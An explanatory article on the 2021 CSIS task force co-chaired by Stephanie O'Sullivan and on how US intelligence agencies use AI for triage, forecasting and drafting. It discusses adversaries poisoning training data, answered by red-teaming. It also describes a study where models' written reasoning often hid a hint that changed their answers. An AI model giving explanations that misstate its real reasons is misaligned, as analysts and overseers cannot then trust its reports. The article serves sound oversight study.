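# Stephanie O'Sullivan's case for adopting AI in US intelligence analysis

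## O'Sullivan, the CSIS task force and whose arguments these are

Stephanie O'Sullivan is an American engineer and former intelligence official. From 2011 to 2017 she was Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence (PDDNI), the second post in the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. In 2020 she became co-chair of a task force on technology and intelligence at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In its final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, published in January 2021, the task force argued that the agencies must adopt artificial intelligence quickly because they collect far more material than their analysts can get through, and that human analysts should go on making the judgements. It is hard to establish how much of that argument is O'Sullivan's own, even though she co-chaired the task force.

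### How intelligence reaches a policymaker

The US government's intelligence agencies are collectively called the intelligence community (IC). The CIA recruits human sources, the National Security Agency intercepts communications, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works on imagery and maps, and others serve the armed forces or particular departments. In 2016 there were 16 agencies, or 17 with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to The Cipher Brief's *IC Says Goodbye to one of its Highest Ranking Women*. Congress created that office after the commission on the 11 September 2001 attacks issued its report, so that someone would be responsible for putting together clues held by separate agencies.

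Suppose the White House wants to know whether a foreign army is about to move. Officials record the question as a requirement and rank it against the others. Collectors then look for an answer. Case officers ask their sources, listening stations intercept calls, and satellites photograph the bases. Specialists process what comes in, for instance by translating it, and pass it to analysts. An all-source analyst reads secret reporting of every kind alongside public information and writes an assessment of what is happening and what may happen next. Intelligence officers use the word "tradecraft" for the methods and standards of collecting, weighing and explaining this information. The finished assessment goes to readers including the president, who gets a selection of assessments every day in the President's Daily Brief.

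In *Not on My Watch*, a 2016 interview with the geospatial intelligence magazine *trajectory*, O'Sullivan described where the analysts' part ends. She said she gave the president the straightest facts and insight she could, then left the room before the talk turned to policy.

The task force thought this sequence was outdated. Its members wrote that the agencies turn by reflex to their own sources and satellites when the answer may already be in their files or in open sources. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is what analysts draw from public or commercial material such as news, social media and commercial satellite images. The task force wanted officers to search existing holdings and open sources first and to keep expensive, risky secret collection for what nothing else can reveal, chiefly the intentions of hostile states and groups. That only works if something can sort through all the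 material. Triage, the automatic sorting of incoming material so that analysts see the most relevant items first, is therefore the simplest and most often discussed use of AI in this field.

The task force used "AI" to mean a computer system's ability to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. Its work predated ChatGPT by nearly two years, and it mostly had in mind software that identifies objects in images and software that processes human language.

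### From ocean engineering to the ODNI

O'Sullivan got into intelligence by accident. Just out of engineering school and living on a boat, she answered a vaguely worded advertisement for an ocean engineer and found that the company worked for the intelligence agencies. According to *Stephanie O’Sullivan*, a career summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), she worked for the contractor TRW and the Office of Naval Intelligence before joining the CIA in 1995. There she rose through the Directorate of Science and Technology, which develops and deploys technical tools for collection and analysis. Her responsibilities ranged from power sources to biotechnology, and she headed the directorate for four years. According to Virginia Tech's *Stephanie O'Sullivan*, she became Associate Deputy Director of the CIA in December 2009 and Principal Deputy Director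 of National Intelligence (PDDNI) in February 2011, and left in January 2017. She was later a Distinguished Fellow at CSET.

O'Sullivan built and bought technology, then ran organisations. None of these posts was as an all-source analyst, the job the argument about AI mostly concerns, though as PDDNI she read the analysts' work every morning and briefed the president from it.

O'Sullivan had earlier given a much more favorable account of technology in the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2011) reported that, before her confirmation, she told the Senate Intelligence Committee that research at the CIA had improved substantially and that there had been "a marked increase in cutting edge technology" reaching operations. FAS contrasted this with a 2006 finding by the Intelligence Science Board, an advisory body, that something was hindering innovation across the community.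 O'Sullivan had run the CIA directorate in question for years, so she was partly assessing her own work. Ten years later the task force she co-chaired judged the IC "flatly behind the technology curve". Both claims can be true, because the first was about one agency's laboratories and the second covered AI and related technology across all the agencies.

### O'Sullivan in her own words

O'Sullivan's support for cooperation among intelligence agencies is well documented. In a 2016 interview with The Cipher Brief, she compared the principal deputy director of national intelligence to the conductor of an orchestra. She said that each agency wants to be the one that finds the vital clue, and that the director's office works out where the pieces fit. She expected the advantage over the next decade or so to come from "the ability to know what our whole set of capabilities are" and from using them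 together. These remarks are about cooperation, and nothing in the interview connects them to AI.

A search found no statements in which O'Sullivan mentions AI by name. The closest is a news report of a talk she gave in Washington as PDDNI, Route Fifty's *In cyber's 'pre-9-11 moment,' intell agencies turn to automation* (2012). Budgets were tight, and O'Sullivan said that the community would cut whole programmes to protect research, cyber technology and its workforce. The article then says that agencies cannot afford enough people to go through all their data, so they need technology to do the initial analysis and flag critical items for human review, though people will still have to analyse and use the data. This is very close to the case the task force made eight years later, but the passage is the reporter's paraphrase, without quotation marks, so it is unclear how much of it came from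 O'Sullivan.

The 2012 argument was also different in that automation was meant to make up for staff the agencies could not pay for. By 2021 the task force based its case on the growth of data and the speed of foreign rivals, and thought the agencies would need AI just to keep their standing.

Two of O'Sullivan's other statements are indirectly relevant. In the trajectory interview, she put big data analytics among the greatest challenges facing the community, "both as a threat and an opportunity". She explained that the techniques find patterns in massive amounts of data, and that others could use them against American operations, for instance to identify an officer working under cover. The task force made the same point at length about China and Russia. In *Innovation and Diversity in the Cyber Fight*, a speech at a university in Georgia about cyber security and the value of diverse teams,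 O'Sullivan (2015) told managers to trust younger staff who want to take "a smart risk" and to give them "top cover" so that they can sometimes fail. In its 2021 report, the task force also asked leaders to give their workforce the "necessary top cover" for innovation. The phrase is common in Washington, so its reuse doesn't prove anything about who drafted the passage, but the speech does show that O'Sullivan had been making the report's complaint about fear of failure in public for years.

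### The task force and its findings

CSIS (2020) announced the task force on 5 March 2020, with two co-chairs and twelve commissioners. O'Sullivan's co-chair was Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, who left the task force at the end of July 2020. Haines was the nominee for Director of National Intelligence by the time the report came out (University of Texas Intelligence Studies Project, *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence*, 2021). The task force addressed its main recommendations to "the new director", so in effect it was writing to its former co-chair. One of these recommendations was to make the PDDNI, O'Sullivan's old post, the senior official responsible for innovation across the intelligence community.

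CSIS introduced eleven of the twelve commissioners by their former government posts, most of them senior jobs in intelligence or defence. The exception was Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford. The other eleven included former deputy directors of the CIA and the NSA, a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Jason Matheny, who had run the agencies' advanced research arm and then founded CSET. The group's inside knowledge of the agencies is more useful for judging how they behave than for judging how well a given piece of software works.

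The project was entirely unclassified and ran for about a year, with three months each on collection, analysis and distribution. Brian Katz, a CSIS fellow who served as research director, wrote three preparatory briefs in 2020: *The Intelligence Edge*, an overview, in April; *The Collection Edge* in July; and *The Analytic Edge* in October. The staff reviewed the literature and held dozens of interviews and briefings with officials, congressional staff, researchers and companies, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Primer AI. The commissioners met formally three times to hear initial findings and respond.

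The report is a digest of expert opinion. The task force ran no experiments and did not measure how any tool performed on analysts' work. Its research question covered the opportunities for integrating advanced technology, the obstacles, and what the agencies and their partners should do, which presupposes that they should integrate it. In the report's pages on ethics, however, the task force warned that agencies rushing to adopt AI might not first ask why they should use it at all.

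The result was more than 100 recommendations and three main findings:

- Technology available now, and not only in the future, can improve intelligence work at every stage, from directing satellites to presenting results to policymakers.
- The main obstacle is the culture of the agencies.
- If the agencies do not adapt, they will lose ground to adversaries, above all China and Russia, and private firms working from open sources will make them irrelevant to the policymakers they serve.

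### Who is speaking

It would be wrong to quote the report as O'Sullivan's words. CSIS presents it as the task force's collective work and thanks the co-chairs for their leadership. It also states that it takes no specific policy positions and that the views are solely those of the authors. The three briefs carry only Katz's name, and CSIS credits only Katz on its web page for the final report. CSIS listed ten commissioners as featured participants in the online launch on 14 January 2021. O'Sullivan was not among them, so the launch is not a source for her views. Her absence is no sign of disagreement, since people miss events for many ordinary reasons and two of the commissioners were not listed either.

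O'Sullivan led the project and stayed to the end, so it is reasonable to assume she supports its general direction. The specific wording and figures are the task force's, except in the briefs, where they are Katz's.

### Who had an interest

Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services paid for the work. All four sell technology, data or consulting to government. The task force recommended that the agencies "move rapidly" to buy commercial AI applications and that they loosen their contracting rules. Firms like these would gain from both. Booz Allen promotes the report in *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, on its own website, and discloses there that it was a sponsor.

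A vested interest is a reason to check a claim, but it does not refute the claim. The claims that the technology is ready and that the agencies' own habits are the obstacle need the most checking, because a vendor would want a buyer to believe both.

O'Sullivan also had interests. The fullest list from the time is in *Stephanie L. O’Sullivan Joins Huntington Ingalls Industries’ Board of Directors* (2021), which the shipbuilder and defence contractor HII published six days after the report's launch. The most recent list is in HII's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before they vote.

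| Organisation | HII's list, January 2021 | HII's list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen Hamilton (sponsor) | Advisory board | Absent |
| Noblis, Peraton | Advisory boards | Absent |
| The Aerospace Corporation | Board, since June 2017 | Absent |
| Battelle Memorial Institute | Board | Absent |
| CIA Officers Memorial Foundation | Board | Absent |
| HRL Laboratories | Board | Board |
| HII | Board, from 15 January 2021 | Board |
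| Accenture Federal Services | Absent; joined September 2021 | Absent |
| Centrus Energy | Absent; joined 2024 | Left 2025 |
| In-Q-Tel | Absent | Trustee |

The first row matters most because it shows that the co-chair had a tie to one of the sponsors when the report came out. HII said in January 2021 that O'Sullivan "continues to serve" on an advisory board at Booz Allen, but did not say when she joined or whether she was paid. Accenture (2021) announced her seat there that September, too late to affect the report, and her HII seat took effect the day after the launch. Both companies work for the government, however, so any account of her position since then should include both seats. A seat's absence from the 2026 list suggests that the seat has ended but does not prove it, since a company need not list every advisory role.

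HII's current biography, *Stephanie L. O'Sullivan*, lists the same two outside boards as the proxy statement, HRL Laboratories and In-Q-Tel, and adds that she still supports studies for the Defense Department, the ODNI and the CIA. In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investor that the CIA helped create in 1999 to fund young companies whose technology the agencies might use. IQT's *our team* page also lists her as a trustee. The task force had recommended that In-Q-Tel lead a single strategy for the agencies' dealings with venture capital. O'Sullivan appears to have joined its board after the report, so her seat is poor evidence of a conflict of interest in 2021, but anything she says about In-Q-Tel now comes from one of its trustees.

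## Which work goes to the machine and which stays with the analyst

The task force's case for AI starts with the growing gap between what the agencies collect and what analysts can read. In the October 2020 CSIS brief on analysis, Katz quoted the ODNI's own AI strategy, in which the office acknowledged that the pace of data generation had "long ago exceeded our collective ability to understand it". The task force called the growth exponential but gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much of the unread material would have mattered.

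The advice to search existing files and open sources first rests on the claim that many answers are already available. During the Cold War, the agencies' files were small compared with the number of questions policymakers asked. Now sensors record so much that the answer to a new question may be in a file nobody has opened, or in commercial images and financial data that anyone can buy.

The last step in the argument concerns competition from private organisations, which can buy the same images and rent the same computing power as the agencies. The task force expected them to produce equally good analysis faster and at a fraction of the cost. This is the weakest step, because the task force gave little evidence for it and its sponsors included firms that sell data and analysis. Katz's brief made the narrower claim that outsiders would match the agencies on current events, while the agencies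 kept their advantage in secret collection. But the proposal to search first would save money and reduce risk even if there were no private rivals.

A more recent argument complicates the preference for open data. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer, expects AI to make technical collection cheap and widely available, which raises the value of what only human sources can supply. That fits the task force's plan to save secret collection for hostile intentions. But Mulligan also expects AI to flood public information with fabrications, so an agency that searches open sources first would have to spend more of its time checking them, often against secret reporting. Human reporting can be faked too, since an agent who has lost access can use a language model to invent plausible reports.

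### One analyst's day

Katz described the analyst of 2020 as juggling several message queues, separate shared drives, hand-kept spreadsheets and faulty map files, with no way to see them together. The task force proposed four kinds of help for analysts, including those who have to say whether a foreign army is about to move.

The analyst has hundreds of new reports each morning. Software ranks them by the analyst's subject and past reading, much as an online shop recommends products, so someone who valued one intercept gets a related report from a human source. It also groups reports on the same topic, summarises them and tags each with times, places and names. The analyst reads the top of the list and samples the rest.

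Other software looks for patterns. Over months it has built a baseline of activity at the army's bases, including the usual number of vehicles and amount of radio traffic, and it flags departures from that baseline. The task force was especially interested in small changes, which are easy to miss in the daily flow and can add up to a strategic surprise. The software can also map the network of officers, units and places and estimate who has the most influence in it.

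Katz acknowledged that many daily products on conflict zones just summarize news and other open material, because secret reporting arrives late. When a policymaker wants an update, software can draft that summary, and the analyst corrects it and adds context.

By the afternoon the analyst thinks the army is only exercising. Software now looks for reports that suggest otherwise, checks how accurate earlier judgements on the subject were and suggests other explanations. CSIS's final report raises the possibility of requiring analysts to answer the software's counter-case before their work goes to review. This is the most demanding of the four uses for the software, because it has to produce something close to a rival judgement.

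The task force wanted agencies to start with the easiest uses, by buying commercial tools for ranking, summarising and sorting (recommendation 9, or R9). But a ranking system that learns from what an analyst opens will tend to supply more of the same, which makes it harder to test judgements. The task force saw this danger, at least for policymakers' reading lists, and suggested tuning some systems to find reports that contradict the analyst. An agency would need both kinds of system, and somebody would have to decide how much an analyst sees from each.

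### Why begin with open data

The task force expected AI to succeed early with open-source material because there is so much of it to sort. Katz's brief adds that this material is easier to label, and the software of the time had to learn from large amounts of labelled data. A company can hire casual workers to label public photographs, but only people with security clearances can label secret ones, and they are few and busy. But a model trained on open data may be hard to move onto classified systems, where the analysts work.

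The task force proposed an "AI-OSINT Red Cell" in the CIA's Directorate of Analysis (R10). A red cell in intelligence work is usually a small team that challenges accepted views. This one would have had the newest AI tools, data scientists and training, and would have worked on one difficult problem, such as foreign disinformation campaigns. If it succeeded, other parts of the CIA would copy it. The task force thought a working demonstration would persuade people faster than "any paper or speech".

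The task force wanted a problem that suited open data and AI. Choosing one is a reasonable way to spread the tools but a poor way to find out whether they work, because a success would show little about problems that don't suit them, such as working out a closed leadership's plans. A fair test would compare the cell with analysts working on the same questions without the tools, and would let colleagues see if the cell failed.

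### The line between "what" and "why"

The task force considered AI most useful for establishing what is happening, and left people to explain why, because that takes knowledge of history, personalities and motives. The final report states that AI "neither can nor should" replace analysts and their judgement.

Katz's brief has a finer version, with five questions:

| Question | Who answers it best, according to Katz in 2020 |
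|---|---|
| What is happening? | AI |
| What is its impact? | AI can help measure it |
| Why is it happening? | Mainly people |
| What is the outlook? | People, though AI may improve |
| What does it imply for US policy? | People |

So Katz expected the division of work between analysts and machines to change in part. Elsewhere in the brief he went further and suggested that open-source tools might "supplement or even substitute for" analysts in long-range political and economic forecasting, where the agencies' record was mixed. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the final report's unqualified statement that AI cannot replace analysts.

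Questions about *what* is happening and *why* also overlap, so an analyst can't finish one and then begin the other. Satellite images may show trucks leaving a base, but whether this is an exercise or the start of an invasion depends on what the commanders intend, which is a *why* question.

The claim that machines cannot do some analytic work is separate from the claim that they should not, but the task force mostly supported both with the same reason, that people have judgement and context which machines lack. If machines acquire enough of either, the second claim needs another reason. The task force did give one, warning that policymakers who can tune their own reading lists may choose analysis that suits their policy, so an analyst has to make sure they also see what they would rather not. The analyst would still have that duty even if the software became better at analysis.

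Katz's main reason for saying AI cannot do strategic analysis was that such analysis mixes rules, intuition and cultural knowledge, and that AI would be of limited use for tasks nobody can define digitally. Large language models have weakened that argument because they learn from examples of writing and reasoning, without anyone first defining the task.

### Two objections from opposite sides

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held workshops on the subject in Washington and Canberra in November 2023 and February 2024. In SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), the two groups thought future AI systems would transform analysis as a whole, and they criticised a common view among practitioners that AI is "just another software tool".

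SCSP and ASPI based their case largely on timing. Agencies are slow to change their training, budgets and standards, so if they plan around today's AI, it will be out of date by the time they are ready for it. On this view, any fixed list of human tasks is a mistake. The two groups therefore wanted managers to plan for what AI might do in three to five years, and to examine the whole process to see which stages were still necessary. If software can check a draft's sources and logic, for example, a paper may need fewer layers of review, and first-line managers, who spend much of their time reviewing, may need a different job.

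The disagreement with the task force is smaller than it sounds. Workshop participants agreed that, for the time being, generative AI would not replace analysts, whose "expert intuition" it couldn't match. They divided the work for 2024 almost as the task force did, but expected that division to change. One of their forecasts has proved right. The report listed agents, systems that choose their own steps towards a goal, as a coming advance, and by 2026 they were in wide use.

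Practitioners at the same workshops raised the opposite objection. They accepted help with search and sorting, but warned against software that screens out everything except the most relevant reports. Analysts become experts partly by sorting reports themselves. They learn how a country works from loosely relevant material, which sometimes turns out to be the first sign of something new.

The task force's plan gives "what" to the machine so that analysts have more time for "why", but analysts may learn to answer "why" by working through "what". Any harm would also show up late, because today's senior analysts learned by doing that work themselves and can tell when a summary has missed the point. Their successors might not be able to, and nobody would find out until those successors were in charge.

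The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is workshop opinion. SCSP and ASPI did not measure whether analysts lost skill, and the practitioners did not estimate how much unsorted reading an analyst needs. An agency could test it fairly cheaply by giving some new analysts a ranked queue and others an unranked one, then comparing their judgements a year or two later. It could also mix randomly chosen reports into everyone's queue. The worry is a reason to be careful about how new analysts use these tools, but a much weaker reason to keep the tools from veterans.

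### What the CIA says it is doing

At an SCSP event in April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026).

Accounts of that report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, while *AI+Intelligence Summit*, from SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". The difference matters because the task force proposed AI-assisted reports, and a report with no human author exceeds the limit it set. None of the three accounts identifies the report's subject or readers. "Intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of newly collected information, which would be a much smaller step than a finished assessment.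 The episode shows little more than the CIA's willingness to try this.

Under Ellis's plans, Semafor reported, the CIA wants AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. They will sort material and flag trends, tasks the task force listed in 2021. Defense One quotes Ellis as saying that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but also that it will help to draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, and compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. The task force had imagined mach ​ine drafts of routine updates. An analyst can still reject a machine's draft conclusion, but starting from one leaves some of the thinking to the software.

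Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents. His view is close to that of SCSP and ASPI. SCSP reports that the change should free officers for critical thinking, mentoring and difficult judgements, but the cautious practitioners fear it will erode them. Neither side has published results. A count of 300 projects doesn't show how many analysts use them or whether their assessments have improved.

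### The contest the task force asked for

The task force proposed that agencies find out by running forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of the two, with one team limited to open sources (R14). It wrote that the accuracy of analysis should be "an empirical matter". An earlier contest, the HFC, compared people with statistical models on geopolitical questions and tested whether seeing the models' predictions helped people. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) uses 1,055 forecasts from that contest, made by 111 people on 52 questions.

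Tournaments of this kind are now common outside the agencies, and their results have changed quickly. AI systems are usually compared with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, filters it and combines forecasts from several models.

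ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Some are generated automatically from data series such as share prices and counts of conflict events, and AI has an obvious advantage on these because they mostly require looking up figures and past frequencies. The others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern events with no close precedent. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on those as well. This result is more important because those questions are much closer to the ones an intelligence analyst faces.

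Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Forecasting Research Institute compared machines that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the point is correct, and the institute concedes that its comparison gets less reliable with time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of bots against a team of professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

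| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference is too small to separate from chance (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A year earlier, the human lead was large and clear. As late as spring 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, rejected claims that AI had caught up with the best people. Some experienced forecasters have changed their minds since. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best people on social and political questions, though a year earlier he had written that they couldn't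 compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he cites public evidence that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament.

There is less evidence on forecasts made by people and AI together than the enthusiasm for "human-machine teaming" (the usual name for the division of work the task force wanted) would suggest. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes what appears to be the same experiment and notes that people improved even with an assistant set up to be overconfident, for unclear reasons. The experiment shows that AI helps people forecast, but not whether people still improve the forecasts of AI systems that are as good as the best forecasters.

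In principle, a person and a machine can forecast better together than either can alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose they are equally accurate and neither leans consistently one way. If *r* is the correlation between their errors, the average of their two forecasts has an expected squared error (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either alone. Averaging therefore halves the expected squared error when their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0) and leaves it unchanged when their errors are identical (*r* = 1). *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that a weaker forecaster with independent errors can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues for combining superforecasters with AI. But adding forecasters indiscriminately can hurt. When Wilson combined all 274 bots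 instead of the best ten, the score against the professionals fell to −12.08.

This suggests a reason to keep analysts involved that differs from the task force's. Their value to a forecast depends on having information the machine lacks, perhaps from a conversation with a case officer or a secret report outside its data. If they spend the day editing the machine's summaries, their errors will come to resemble its own, and they will add less to the forecast.

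### Where the line runs now

Katz's "outlook" question can now largely go to the machine when it is public and has a clear answer by a set date. Intelligence questions are often messier. Policymakers want to know what will happen *if* they impose sanctions or send a carrier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the open challenges for AI, though Alexander thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasts. A conditional forecast is partly a claim about causes, so it is the closest a tournament comes to testing "why". No team in the contests described here had access to classified reports, so the comparison the task force most needed is also missing.

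The line drawn in 2021 is more useful as a rule about responsibility than as a description of what machines can do, which is now out of date. There is a good practical reason to keep the rule for motives and policy implications. An agency can count how often a system was right about whether armies moved, and use that record to decide how far to rely on it. No event settles why a leader chose war, so no comparable record can justify giving that question to a machine. Analysts have no such record either, and their confidence in their own explanations deserves the same scrutiny.

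## Whether analysts can trust what the machine returns

AI makes it harder for US intelligence analysts to meet parts of the written standard for their work. After the faulty 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law that led to this common standard, now set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). Analysts must describe how good their sources are, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations and explain their uncertainty. An analyst who concludes that the foreign army is only exercising should be able to show which reports support that conclusion, what assumptions they made and how confident they are.

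CSIS's final report concedes that the logic behind the most sophisticated AI systems "may or may not be knowable". Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA who once briefed President George W. Bush, thought analysts therefore could not rely on such a system for a conclusion. She said, in remarks reported by Breaking Defense, that she could not imagine answering a president's "why?" with "the black box just told me so". But she welcomed software that finds overlooked reports, alerts analysts to events overnight and plots units on a map.

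*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet two of the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. McMahon, a government intelligence analyst, uses the example of a suspected spy under surveillance. The tool should report that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the roadside, and should cite the surveillance team's reports. If it calls the driving evasive, it should mark that as an interpretation and cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, it should revise its findings. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why that is less persuasive. McMahon thinks AI tools may well be able to do all this, but the study did not test any.

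These criteria mostly concern the argument, and analysts can check an argument without knowing how the software produced it. If every claim has a citation, they can read the cited reports, see whether the conclusion follows and defend it to a president in their own words. Weissgold's objection is strongest when the software gives analysts no argument to check, such as when it returns a probability without reasoning or leaves a report out of the queue. Triage, which almost everyone accepts, is therefore harder to check in one respect than a drafted paragraph.

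### What a filter leaves out

Some made-up figures illustrate the problem. Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive, 100 of them matter, and a filter flags 95% of those 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Rejected | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The machine cuts the reading by about 99%. But analysts would still have to read about 106 flagged items for every useful one, because there are so many irrelevant items that even a 1% error rate produces thousands of false alarms. At a minute each, the flagged items would take one person more than four working weeks to read.

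The five misses are more worrying because nobody will see them unless someone samples the rejected items, and random sampling is a weak check. Someone who read 10,000 rejected items, about as many as the filter flagged, would have only a 5% chance of finding any of the five. If the filter broke and rejected all 100, a sample of that size would still contain none of them more than a third of the time.

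A better check is to plant items known to be important and count how many the filter flags. With 200 planted items, a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 85% would be clear. But planted items resemble what the agency already looks for, so this check doesn't measure whether the filter would miss something new. The agency could run a second, differently built filter and have people read the items on which the two disagree to look for such misses.

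### How the output can go wrong

Those figures hold only if the filter keeps working as well as it did in tests. CSIS gives several reasons why it might not. The table pairs each reason with the task force's main remedy, using invented examples from the army's bases.

| Failure | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Brittleness: small changes in conditions cause strange errors | Software counts vehicles well until it snows | Stress tests (R98) |
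| Drift: performance changes after deployment | The army buys new radios, so the old baseline no longer fits | Continuous monitoring and retraining (R98) |
| Bias from how analysts frame and label data | Analysts labelled tanks as important but not field hospitals | Documenting bias (R103), with people in the loop until users validate the model |
| Poisoned training data | An adversary plants false images so that the software takes launchers for trucks | An independent red-teaming centre (R97) |
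| Forged source material | A fake video shows the troops going home | Records of where data came from |

R98 recommends that agencies adopt the best available practice in testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks made before and during use. The task force attributed drift to systems that learn as they operate. Many deployed models don't, but they can still drift when the world changes or the supplier updates them. The advice to keep people in the loop only until users have validated a model therefore seems too lenient, because validation can go out of date. An agency would also need a rule for bringing people back.

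The task force wanted a national centre for red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. The centre would bring together technical specialists and country experts who could imitate a realistic adversary. Ordinary tests are poor at finding poisoned data because a poisoned model can behave normally on everything except the cases the attacker chose. The task force also saw that an adversary without access to the AI could still stop analysts from using it by convincing them it was compromised.

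To deal with forged material, the task force wanted agencies to document and protect the "pedigree" of what enters their systems rather than ban outside data. Such records are useful, but even a reliable record of which account posted a video doesn't establish that the video is real.

The task force also proposed common standards for explaining AI's part in a product (R101) and "model cards" (R102), short documents that describe what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. A model card could list snow as a known problem only if somebody had tested the software on snowy images.

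### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

McMahon recommends the standards for explainable AI from NIST, the US standards agency, one of which is that an explanation should correctly reflect the process that produced the output. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the explanation analysts need, but that reasoning can make sense without meeting this standard.

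In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

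Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are a poor guide to what an agency would buy today. But the design is closely relevant to intelligence work, where a hint could be a forged report or a question worded to reveal what the analyst already thinks. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame told an April 2026 panel that neither government nor industry yet had AI that could explain its decisions well enough, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). Analysts should therefore treat a model's stated reasoning as a draft argument to check against the sources, not as evidence of how the model reached its answer.

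Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI told the same panel that AI tends not to admit when it doesn't know an answer. She also thought policymakers frustrated by opaque intelligence might ask their own language models for advice. Agencies that reject AI because it is opaque could then lose readers to those models.

### Whether people catch the errors

Nearly every remedy ends with a person checking the output. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

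Experiments in other professions support the worry. McMahon cites a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants tasks to do with or without GPT-4. The consultants with GPT-4 did better on tasks that suited it, but they were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to get the right answer on a task the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong.

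McMahon wants AI literacy courses for the whole intelligence workforce, but such training did not make doctors immune to a language model's errors in a small trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the rest. Some of the gap reflects the loss of good help rather than harm from bad advice, because the comparison group had correct suggestions.

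Neither study involved intelligence analysts, whose training may make them more suspicious, and today's models make fewer mistakes. But analysts could also pay less attention when a model makes fewer mistakes. In another experiment McMahon cites, Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters put in less effort when their AI was better.

McMahon proposes amending ICD 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their evidence and confidence. That would usefully clarify who is responsible, but it wouldn't make the judgment independent. A more practical measure would be for analysts to write down a provisional view before they see the machine's. Human review alone shows only that someone had the chance to object, so agencies could also occasionally plant errors in AI drafts and count how many the reviewers find.

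### Americans' data

Searching open sources first can intrude on the privacy of people who have nothing to do with foreign intelligence. If an agency buys phone location records to follow a foreign officer's travels, those records may also show the movements of thousands of Americans. CSIS acknowledges that such broad searches could conflict with existing privacy and civil liberties rules, which were written for narrower, targeted searches.

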